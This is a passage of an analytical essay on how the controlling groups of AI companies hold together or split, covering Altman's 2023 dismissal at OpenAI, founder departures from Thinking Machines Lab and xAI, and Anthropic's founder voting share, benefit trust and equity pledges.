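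Altman rejected the other witnesses' description of him as dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", then changed this to a plain yes (Quartz, 2026). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him almost no justification for it. When the lawyer said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

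Altman's complaint about procedure is strong, because the directors never put the accusations to him before they voted, and at least some had reached them third-hand. His denial of the accusations themselves is harder to accept in full, because Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all described similar behaviour. Their accounts were not fully independent, but Murati's list from 2022 and the directors' own dealings with Altman did not depend on Sutskever's memo. Altman may also have contradicted himself without planning to deceive anyone. He has described himself as having been too eager to avoid conflict, and a manager who tells each colleague what they want to hear will often give conflicting accounts.

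The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that its public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. They also found that the directors had acted too fast, without a full inquiry and without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. The lawyers concluded that the directors had been within their rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

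Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Altman kept his job and regained his board seat. But the finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is only weak evidence that the board was wrong to fire him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less serious conduct. OpenAI also published only the summary, so outsiders can't check which accusations the lawyers believed.

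The review was also overseen by two directors, Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in a deal that needed Altman's consent. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. Even so, they would have found it very difficult to conclude that Altman should be removed, four months after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave if he did not return.

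### Safety, trust or management

Most of the evidence contradicts the many early accounts that presented the dismissal as a revolt by people who feared AI. *OpenAI #12*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, calls this a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. The directors did not mention a dangerous model in their statement, and D'Angelo didn't mention one to Nadella. WilmerHale ruled out safety as the reason for the decision. Murati, who supplied much of the material, said her concerns were only about management.

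Altman's honesty mattered so much to the directors partly because of safety. They were supposed to make sure that OpenAI's AI benefited humanity, and they depended on him to tell them what the company was doing. Some of the accusations were that he had misled people about safety procedures, including in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. On the Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever had reportedly told another director that Altman should not have his finger on the button. At the trial, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

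Ordinary grievances mattered too. In October 2023 Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever saw as a slight. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Sutskever then warned directors he might quit, but his lawyer called the claim "categorically false".

The immediate cause of Altman's removal was the board's distrust of him, and most of the examples were of bad management. A board at any company might dismiss a chief executive it no longer believed, and Wasserman's figures suggest that such dismissals are common at ordinary start-ups. The belief that OpenAI was building AGI shows more clearly in what the directors did next. Most boards would have given in on Friday evening, when the executives threatened to leave, but these directors held out for four days and discussed giving the company's leadership to a competitor. At least one of them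 thought that losing the company might be better than leaving the wrong people in charge of it.

### Who controlled the company

Four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were off the board, and three votes were enough to decide anything. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo therefore still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind, and could legally have kept Shear in charge for as long as they liked. They gave up on Tuesday because they might have been left with a company that had few researchers, no new investment and a hostile main partner.

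So the directors had formal control, but they could exercise it only as long as staff and Microsoft went along with them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not dismiss anyone, but it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power and could offer its staff jobs. Nadella could also wait, since he would be working with Altman whichever way the dispute ended. The employees had no formal say either, but they would have been hard to replace, and for a few days almost all of them were making the same demand.

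Altman did not get everything he wanted. He was off the board for more than three months, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat. By March 2024 Altman was back on the board, and D'Angelo was the only one of its seven members who had voted against him. The new directors had the same legal power to dismiss him, but they knew that the other directors who had used it had lost their seats.

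Altman did not need most of OpenAI's directors, so the board was only superficially like the court of supporters in Myerson's theory. He could run the company without Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo as long as he had the researchers and Microsoft's computers. Of the four directors who dismissed him, Sutskever was the only one who also led researchers whose work the company depended on, and the only one who changed sides.

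## Why founders left xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

OpenAI's staff got their way in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. At xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, founders left, mostly in ones and twos, and no group of them tried to take over the company. A founding team can lose its members this way because rivals offer them more than they would give up by leaving, or because the leader can manage without them and doesn't try very hard to keep them.

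### When a founder stays

A founder's shares in a young company usually vest, meaning that she earns them gradually over several years and loses the unvested ones if she leaves. Vested shares don't hold her, because she keeps them either way. Roughly, she stays if

w + dU + m ≥ o.

Here w is her pay over the next few years, U is the paper value of her unvested shares, and d is what she thinks each dollar of that paper value is worth, given that the company might fail. The term m is the value she places on the influence and mission she would give up, and o is what a rival offers in money and position. If she would rather work for the rival at the same pay, m is negative.

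Meta has reportedly offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. Suppose it offers $300 million to a co-founder whose unvested shares are 1.5% of her company and who would earn $2 million over the same period if she stayed. At first she thinks the shares are worth half their paper value.

| Situation | Unvested shares, as she values them | Pay | Influence and mission | Total | Does she stay? |
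|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors value the company at $12 billion | $90 million | $2 million | $100 million | $192 million | No |
| The valuation rises to $50 billion | $375 million | $2 million | $100 million | $477 million | Yes |
| It is $50 billion, but her confidence in the shares halves | $188 million | $2 million | $100 million | $290 million | No |
| It is $50 billion, but she loses her authority and would prefer the rival | $375 million | $2 million | −$100 million | $277 million | No |

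Thinking Machines Lab lost founders while its valuation was rising from $12 billion towards a reported $50 billion. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* calls this unusual, and doubts that pay elsewhere explains it because the founders' shares were already worth so much. But a valuation reflects what investors believe, and founders know more than investors about whether the research is working and whether the leaders still get on. Founders who are less confident than investors may leave even while the valuation is rising.

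Departures can also spread, because each resignation gives the remaining founders a reason to lower their estimate of d. This resembles Granovetter's threshold model, except that people are leaving a company instead of signing a letter.

Unvested shares do little to stop a founder from leaving for a very rich rival, which can pay her for whatever she would lose. The rival may pay more than her work is worth to it, because hiring her also damages a competitor. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired Zoph and two colleagues in January 2026, saw a chance to hurt Thinking Machines Lab's fundraising. Investors dislike founders leaving, and the company was then reportedly discussing the $50 billion valuation.

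### Thinking Machines Lab and Meta

Meta first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, but Murati refused a reported $1 billion offer, according to The Next Web (2026). In the summer of 2025, Meta offered several of her researchers large pay packages to join its new AI laboratory. They all declined, and Murati sent her staff a flattering news report about the failed recruiting attempt, as Palazzolo recounts in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*. At that point, everyone Meta had approached evidently still had enough reason to stay.

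Andrew Tulloch had left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta by October, a few months after turning down its earlier offer. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* puts that offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous". 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, explains that the total assumed the highest bonuses and a very strong share price. The sum he accepted is undisclosed. Some later accounts say he received the full $1.5 billion, but they may be confusing the offer he refused with the contract he signed.

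Thinking Machines Lab said he left for personal reasons. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before going to OpenAI in 2023, so he was also returning to an employer he knew well. Money probably influenced his decision, but he had already turned down a great deal of money. Either Meta improved its terms or he came to value his place at Thinking Machines Lab less, and no good public evidence shows which.

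Tulloch left Meta too, in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models. If his package did run for six years and paid out evenly, he left with about 15% of it. This suggests he didn't move only for the money, although someone already very rich may not care much about the other 85%.

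### Two accounts of Zoph's exit

Barret Zoph's departure in January 2026 involved more disagreement. Murati told staff that she had fired him over his conduct, while OpenAI said it had been arranging for weeks to hire him. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting two days before the firing where Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power over decisions. Murati asked why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months.

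By this account, Murati had been worried about his productivity since the previous summer, when she learned that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. He initially denied the relationship. After a break from work, he returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities.

Zoph says the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He says it never gave him performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise false and defamatory. He also said that managers often go back to technical work, and that he had taken time off in the winter because of illness and a death in his family.

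Both accounts could be mostly true. *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination* reports that the summer confrontation broke the two founders' working relationship and led Zoph to talk to competitors. By January, he was probably planning to leave, and she was probably already unhappy with him. Whether she fired him for his conduct or because he was leaving matters a lot for their reputations, but less for what the case shows about cohesion, because the relationship had failed months earlier.

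Zoph had lost authority, asked for more, and left for a company that gave him a senior post. In the condition for staying, his m had fallen and his o was high. His request resembles, on a smaller scale, what happened at OpenAI in 2020, when Dario Amodei reportedly wanted to run all of its research.

Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on the founding team, went to OpenAI on the same day as Zoph, which a quarrel between Murati and Zoph doesn't explain. The Information reported that Simo said OpenAI had been talking to all three for weeks. *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* quotes a source who described a long-running "misalignment on what the company wanted to build", covering the product, the technology and the future, which would make this a split over strategy. But the former researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman said frustrations over product direction had recently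 been resolved, and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return.

Kahn and Goldman offer two more explanations. Young laboratories may struggle to get enough AI chips because suppliers prioritize the large companies, which buy so many. The three men may also have wanted to build things that people would use soon, since they all went to work under Simo, who ran products, instead of OpenAI's head of research. At the time, Thinking Machines Lab had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing models.

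None of these explanations accounts for how quickly the same people moved again. Zoph was leaving OpenAI by June, and *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) called his departure unexplained. In August he became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind (Reuters, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, 2026). Metz joined Meta the same month (MediaPost, *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts*, 2026). Three of the four founders who have left Thinking Machines Lab had also left their next employer within a year. If Murati's management had been the main problem, they should have settled down after leaving. It seems more likely that these researchers move whenever they like.

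Thinking Machines Lab survived. Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, who had spent years at Meta and co-created PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* notes that she announced Chintala's appointment together with Zoph's exit. By April 2026, Meta had reportedly hired seven members of the founding team, which was larger than the group of six co-founders. But a review of LinkedIn profiles in *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* suggests that Thinking Machines Lab was hiring more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. The company could find replacements in the same job market that had drawn its founders away, so losing them was less damaging than it would be in a field where few people could do the work.

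### Whether expectations about AGI raise the price of staying

Expectations about AGI may have contributed to the departures, though nobody has published evidence that Murati and her co-founders argued about who would control it. Axios reports that top researchers weigh pay against access to computing power, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Many people in the industry also expect models to start improving themselves soon.

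A researcher who believes this has a reason to spend the next few years at whichever company is ahead. A small laboratory with fewer chips is then less attractive, even if it pays as well and everyone there gets on. This could break up the weaker companies and concentrate researchers in the stronger ones. That would be an effect of AI on cohesion, but the cause would be fear of missing the important work. The same fear should make the founders of the leading company less likely to leave. There is no direct evidence that it led anyone to leave Thinking Machines Lab.

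### When a large company wants the whole team

Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever said on a podcast in November 2025 that he refused the offer, but that his co-founder Daniel Gross in a sense accepted it by going to Meta, which gave Gross near-term cash. He added that nobody else from the company went with Gross. Kahn and Goldman cite this case and Thinking Machines Lab as examples of Meta poaching a co-founder from a well-funded young company.

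This was a split only if Gross disagreed with Sutskever about selling the company. Sutskever's description suggests that he may have, but Gross might equally have been content to stay until Meta made him an offer. Either way, Sutskever and Murati could each refuse to sell their company, but they couldn't stop Meta from hiring the people who made it valuable.

The founders of Safe Superintelligence faced the same buyer, Meta, but made different choices, so money can't be the full explanation. Gross was an investor by background, while Sutskever had left OpenAI to pursue his own research idea. Sutskever probably had a much higher m, because he could not easily have kept control of his research programme at Meta.

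Inflection's leader, Suleyman, himself accepted an offer to run consumer AI at Microsoft. He and Simonyan moved there in March 2024, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff followed. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models, which let Inflection's investors recover their money. The founders are not known to have quarrelled. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion but had no obvious way to earn enough from its chatbot to pay for ever larger models.

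Inflection is probably weak evidence for small-group cohesion, even though two of its three founders left within two years. Those two, Suleyman and Simonyan, left together for the same employer and took most of their colleagues with them, so the group largely stayed together after leaving the company. Inflection would look like one of the worst cases if we only counted departures.

### How Musk rebuilt xAI

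The pressure on xAI's founders came more from inside the company. Musk merged xAI with the social network X in March 2025. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought the combined company in a share deal that valued it at $250 billion. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left the following week.

On 11 February Musk told staff he was reorganising xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice version, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a planned software company run by AI agents. He said "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also wrote publicly, without naming anyone, that the reorganisation had required parting ways with some people, which implies that he had asked them to go.

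A month later Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time. The Next Web reports that he said its coding tools did not work and that the company was being "rebuilt from the foundations up". The last two of his eleven co-founders, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left before the end of March. Kroiss had led pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and Business Insider had called Nordeen Musk's "right-hand operator".

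| Founder | What is public about the exit | Likeliest kind of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Joined OpenAI | Hire by a rival |
| Christian Szegedy | Little about his reasons | Unclear |
| Igor Babuschkin | Started a venture capital firm | New opportunity |
| Greg Yang | Lyme disease | Illness |
| Tony Wu | Warm farewell to Musk, two days before the reorganisation | Unclear |
| Jimmy Ba | Friendly farewell; reported tension over model performance | Disagreement or dismissal |
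| Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | Left in the weeks around the reorganisation | Unclear; possibly dismissal |
| Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | Left as Musk was rebuilding the company | Unclear; possibly dismissal |

#### Disagreement

Ba's exit is the only one of the eleven with much reported evidence of a dispute. The Next Web says he resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models. Nolan describes wider tensions over technical demands and the pace of product development, and cites a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated because xAI's companion chatbots were used less than he had hoped. Ba wrote warmly of Musk in his farewell and promised to stay on friendly terms with his old colleagues, but like Wu, he had little reason to write anything else.

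These complaints are typical of a company whose products are behind schedule. There is no sign that the founders fought over who would control AGI, as Musk's partners at OpenAI had in 2017. However, Ba was responsible for safety and might have had concerns he kept private.

#### Dismissal

Musk's statement that he parted with some people is hard to weigh, because both he and the founders who left have a motive to claim the decision was theirs. Later departures make his version more believable. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok left between the SpaceX purchase and May 2026 through layoffs, firings and resignations, with some going to Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. The layoffs and firings show that Musk was willing to remove people, so he may well have removed some of the founders too.

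#### Money from the purchase

SpaceX's purchase of xAI might explain the cluster of exits in February and March 2026. A founder with a vested 0.2% stake in xAI would have had $500 million of SpaceX stock after the deal, and could have left without giving any of it up. SpaceX was also preparing to list its shares, so he could expect to sell his fairly soon. The purchase can't explain the exits of Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin, who left between mid-2024 and August 2025.

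Money could plausibly explain when the founders left, but this is unconfirmed. SpaceX paid in shares, so the deal itself gave nobody cash, and founders with a lot of unvested stock would have had a good reason to wait. How strong that reason was depends on how much each founder had vested by February, which isn't public. None of those who left is known to have mentioned money.

#### Illness

Yang fell ill and left before SpaceX bought the company, so his exit doesn't belong with the seven that followed.

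If a split requires disagreement, the evidence supports counting at most one or two of xAI's eleven departures as splits, and even those are uncertain. The Next Web concludes that xAI's problems must have been organisational, since every founder left a company that had just received a huge valuation and SpaceX's resources. That is a reasonable guess, because seven people rarely leave within two months by coincidence. But good offers elsewhere, large blocks of vested shares or dismissals could each explain the same exits.

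### How xAI has done since

Musk has replaced much of the founding team's work by buying Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August 2026. In his first address to Cursor's staff, Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report in The Information for these remarks, which was based on five anonymous insiders.

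In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, most of that team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Imagine had been one of the four areas in Musk's reorganisation nine months earlier. SpaceX also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk reportedly renamed an internal chat group for AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

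In March, Musk was already complaining about coding tools that xAI had built while most of its founders were still there, so their departure probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. Poor results may instead have caused the exits, either because Musk blamed the founders or because they lost confidence in the company. The groups that Mullen and Copper reviewed showed a similar pattern. The exits could then have made the results worse, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

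### Whether xAI had a group to hold together

xAI's controlling group was probably Musk alone. He had money from his other companies, including $2 billion that Tesla invested in January 2026 (its shareholders are suing him over it). He also had the Colossus data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips, and X's users as an audience for Grok. The eleven co-founders supplied expertise, but as far as anyone outside knows they had no power to overrule him.

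A leader in this position keeps a founder only if, compared with the next best person he could hire, her work is worth more to him than her pay and the trouble of managing her. Suppose losing her would delay a model by two months, at a cost of $100 million a month, and a replacement would cost another $50 million. He should then tolerate a lot of disagreement to avoid losing $250 million. But if he thinks she has been building the wrong thing, the delay costs him nothing, because he plans to start again anyway. Musk's remark about rebuilding xAI suggests he saw it roughly this way.

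OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that they could not run the company without its researchers. Musk has not had to learn this at xAI, because his cofounders never threatened to leave together. They left over about 20 months, for different reasons, and went to different places. Even if all eleven had threatened to resign on the same day, he might have let them go. Twitter lost about 80% of its staff within months of his buying it in 2022 and stayed online, which may have convinced him that he could do without most employees.

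A good objection is that although Musk may have been able to stay in charge without his founders, he seems to have needed people like them to build competitive models. Spending $60 billion on Cursor suggests that talent is hard to replace, although the money also bought a product and its customers. But this need for talent affects how well the company does after the founders leave, not whether they could restrain him, which depends on whether he needed their support to stay in charge.

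The public record contains almost no evidence of xAI's founders quarrelling with each other, forming factions, or backing Musk against their colleagues, as one would expect if the group had failed to cohere. The record fits much better with Musk always having been in control and the other founders being employees who left when the job stopped suiting them or him. xAI is therefore poor evidence that groups sharing control of AI break up, and better evidence that one person can keep control of an AI company after all his cofounders have left.

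This conclusion could change if private documents come out. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the company said publicly that he was avoiding a future conflict of interest with Tesla. Most of the emails about absolute control came out only through a lawsuit, and nobody has yet sued over the xAI founders' departures.

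## How Anthropic's founders have stayed together

None of Anthropic's seven founders has left in almost six years, whereas all eleven of Musk's co-founders left xAI within three. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders" as the members of the group that will cast the founders' votes. A founder who quits can lose that membership, and no departure has been reported since, so all seven very probably still worked there in early December.

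Ben Mann's exclusion from the voting group would be the most obvious sign of a hidden break, if there is one, but it doesn't look like the result of a recent quarrel. Dina notes that a company video from December 2024, "A conversation with our cofounders", already featured only seven people. Mann still co-leads Anthropic's experimental products team, and the company says his role has not changed.

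Anthropic is the main evidence that a small group in charge of advanced AI can stay together. Before listing its shares on 19 November 2026, it adopted rules that give the founders new reasons to stay, but most of these rules came too late to explain why none of the founders had left by then.

### One share and seven votes

The seven founders hold their controlling share through a jointly owned company called Founder LLC. The share earns no money, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

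Issuing new stock can't dilute the founders' majority, because the number of votes their share carries grows with the number of ordinary votes. To make up 50.1% of the total, the share needs about 1.004 votes (0.501/0.499) for each ordinary vote. If shareholders have 10 billion ordinary votes, the founders' share has about 10.04 billion. If the company then sells another billion voting shares, the founders' share has about 11.04 billion votes.

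Without this share, the founders would have far less power. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%.

The seven founders decide by majority vote how to cast the 50.1%. Any four of them can therefore direct all of it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), and the three who lose the vote have no separate block to cast against the others. But each founder's vote could matter quite often. If the other six each had an even chance of voting either way, they would split three against three in 20 of 64 cases, so the seventh founder would decide the result 31% of the time. In practice the founders probably agree more often than that, which would make each vote matter less.

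If the siblings always voted together, they would need only two of the other five founders for a majority. If everyone else were equally likely to vote either way, the siblings would get their way 81% of the time, compared with 66% for a founder voting alone.

If the founders can't reach a majority, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of ordinary votes are in favour. Then 70% of the founders' share also counts in favour, and the proposal passes. Founders who can't agree leave the decision to investors, which gives them a good reason to compromise. But a faction that expects investors to take its side could do better by refusing.

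These rules apply only to questions that go to shareholders. There is no public account of how the seven settle other disagreements, such as whether to release a risky model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision.

The share gives founders more reason to stay, since one who quits can lose a say in the controlling vote of one of the world's most valuable companies. But it can't have kept anyone at Anthropic before 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the company's leaders would have extra voting power for the first time.

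### What happens as founders leave

Founders can also lose their place in the group by dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Cause usually means serious misconduct. If that is how Anthropic defines it, four founders can't expel the other three just for disagreeing. The stated reason for a dismissal could then decide whether a founder kept their vote, which would give a dispute like the one over Barret Zoph's exit from Thinking Machines Lab much higher stakes.

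The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days. If nobody replaces those who leave, the number of votes needed falls as the group shrinks:

| Founders in the group | Votes needed | Can they tie if everyone votes? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | Control ends after 90 days | – |

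This limit prevents one person from ending up with the whole 50.1% vote, the way Musk ended up in sole charge of xAI. If Dario Amodei drove out everyone but his sister, the two of them would lose the controlling vote. But the limit does little to discourage the first four departures, because each one gives the remaining founders more influence. With three left, two could direct the controlling vote.

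Dina reports that founders can also name successors in a confidential ranked list, and Ya Libnan reports that these successors count towards the minimum of three. Founder control could therefore outlast most of the founders. A founder thinking of leaving may also worry less about the group if a trusted successor can take the vacant place.

### Giving away most of the money

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which 240 million shares were worth $21.3 billion. A founder with that many shares who kept the pledge would have about $4.3 billion left.

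Financially, the pledge might make leaving slightly more attractive. A founder who still has $1 billion of unvested Anthropic stock would keep only $200 million, but the pledge doesn't cover what a rival would pay her. The effect is probably small, since the founders have had nearly six years to earn their shares, and someone willing to give away $17 billion is unlikely to leave for a large pay package. The pledges are therefore better evidence of what the founders already cared about than of anything binding them to the company.

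The pledges also depend on the voting rules, which let a founder give away 98% of his shares and still vote in the group. Otherwise a founder who kept his promise could lose influence to one who broke it, which could easily start a quarrel. The pledges appear in the 2026 filing, but the founders may have intended something similar for years. The motive behind the pledges, unlike the special share, could therefore have helped keep the group together earlier.

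### The trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Through their stake, the founders largely decide who fills the other three seats, two of which the Amodeis hold. One of the trust's own five seats is empty. The four trustees are Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

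*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and no authority over its daily management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This could help keep the founders together because a founder who lost an argument with Amodei would have someone else to appeal to. It could also make Amodei's promises to his partners easier to believe, which would reduce the commitment problem that helped break up OpenAI's founders.

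But the trust has had less power in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty seat for the trust to fill. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two directors until the trustees filled the seat.

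Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a class of stock that lets them vote on limited matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign, but Anthropic staff who sided with the founders would also have a legal way to resist the trust. A director deciding whether to dismiss Amodei would have to take this into account.

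Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have reassured some founders from 2023 onwards, but it didn't exist in the company's first two years. If the founders had needed it to trust one another, we would expect some to have left during that time.

### What could have held them together earlier

Anthropic's seven founders probably divided their equity evenly in the company's early years. They own roughly equal numbers of shares, with no larger stake for Amodei as chief executive, and seven unequal holdings would be unlikely to end up almost equal by 2026. An even division would have removed one of the questions that split OpenAI in 2017, when Musk wanted a majority for himself.

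Anthropic's founders had equal financial stakes but not equal formal power. Before the listing, only Dario and Daniela Amodei had board seats. The other five founders, like xAI's co-founders, could not overrule their chief executive. But Dario Amodei depended on his co-founders much more than Musk did on his. In 2021, Amodei had no other companies or personal fortune to fall back on, and he needed his colleagues to build the models and attract investors.

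#### Shared work, family and belief

The founders had worked together at OpenAI, and Ya Libnan reports that some had known each other for more than a decade. When they started Anthropic, they already knew how their colleagues behaved under pressure.

It probably also helps that Anthropic's chief executive and president, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. They are less likely than two unrelated executives to compete for the top job, and anyone who tried to remove one of them would probably face opposition from both. But this doesn't explain why the other five founders stayed.

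Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI over the same dispute, but Fairchild's history suggests that this kind of agreement may not last. It probably helped most in the first years, before the company faced questions they had never discussed.

A founder with doubts about the company's direction would also have had nowhere obvious to go. People at OpenAI who wanted more caution could join Anthropic, but anyone at Anthropic who wanted still more would have to start another company, in a field where competing now costs billions of dollars, or stop building frontier models.

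#### Money and success

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. A founder who left in 2022 or 2023 would have missed most of the rise in the value of any unvested shares. Some founders may have stayed in the hope of such a rise, though nobody could be sure then that it would come.

Money explains less now of why Anthropic's founders stay. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and option awards, which is less than a thousandth of what his shares were worth after the listing. Most of a founder's wealth is probably vested, so they would keep it if they left. Most of xAI's founders left when their shares were about to become much easier to sell, and Anthropic's founders have just reached a similar point. If money kept them at the company, some should leave over the next year or two, once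 they can sell freely.

Anthropic's great success may also have kept disagreements small. Mowshowitz describes the summer of 2026 as a rough patch because competitors' models had improved and revenue grew by only 45% in three months, which would be fast growth for most start-ups.

The founders also haven't faced a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. There is no public sign that any of them has tried to remove Amodei, or that they have had to choose a new leader after a serious failure. They may be very good at settling disputes in private, or they may not have had one serious enough to split them. OpenAI's leaders looked fairly united to outsiders until the day the board dismissed Altman.

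The founders seem to have stayed together in the early years mainly because of their shared work, their common reasons for leaving OpenAI and perhaps their equal ownership. Money was a weaker reason to stay then than it was later. Since about 2024, success alone might have been enough to keep most of them, so counting the recent years equally with the early ones would overstate the evidence for cohesion.

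### Hassabis and Legg at DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have stayed together much longer than Anthropic's founders. They met as researchers at University College London before founding DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. There is no sign that Hassabis's handover of Google DeepMind in August 2026 came from a quarrel with Legg, and neither man is known to have left Google.

Suleyman went on leave in 2019 before moving to Google. DeepMind had looked into complaints about how he treated staff, and he later apologised for driving people too hard. His departure looks more like the result of an ordinary dispute about management than of a disagreement over AI.

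Hassabis and Legg also both stayed at DeepMind after losing an important argument with Google. DeepMind's leaders had spent years trying to win more independence, and the talks ended without success in 2021. This was a harder test of cohesion than Anthropic's founders have faced, since they have mostly got what they wanted.

Hassabis and Legg's partnership is weak evidence of how people share control, because Google has had the final say since 2014 and left them little formal control to fight over. Hassabis was also always clearly in charge, while Legg concentrated on the science. The case suggests that two founders can work together for a very long time when neither expects to take the other's job.

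### Dissent below the founders

Anthropic's staff are less united than its founders. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the note, in which he wrote that they were racing towards an AI that could improve itself. He had joined Anthropic that year because he thought it was more cautious than OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

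Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, publicly supported part of the warning. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses people. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this time important staff still at the company endorsed the concern.

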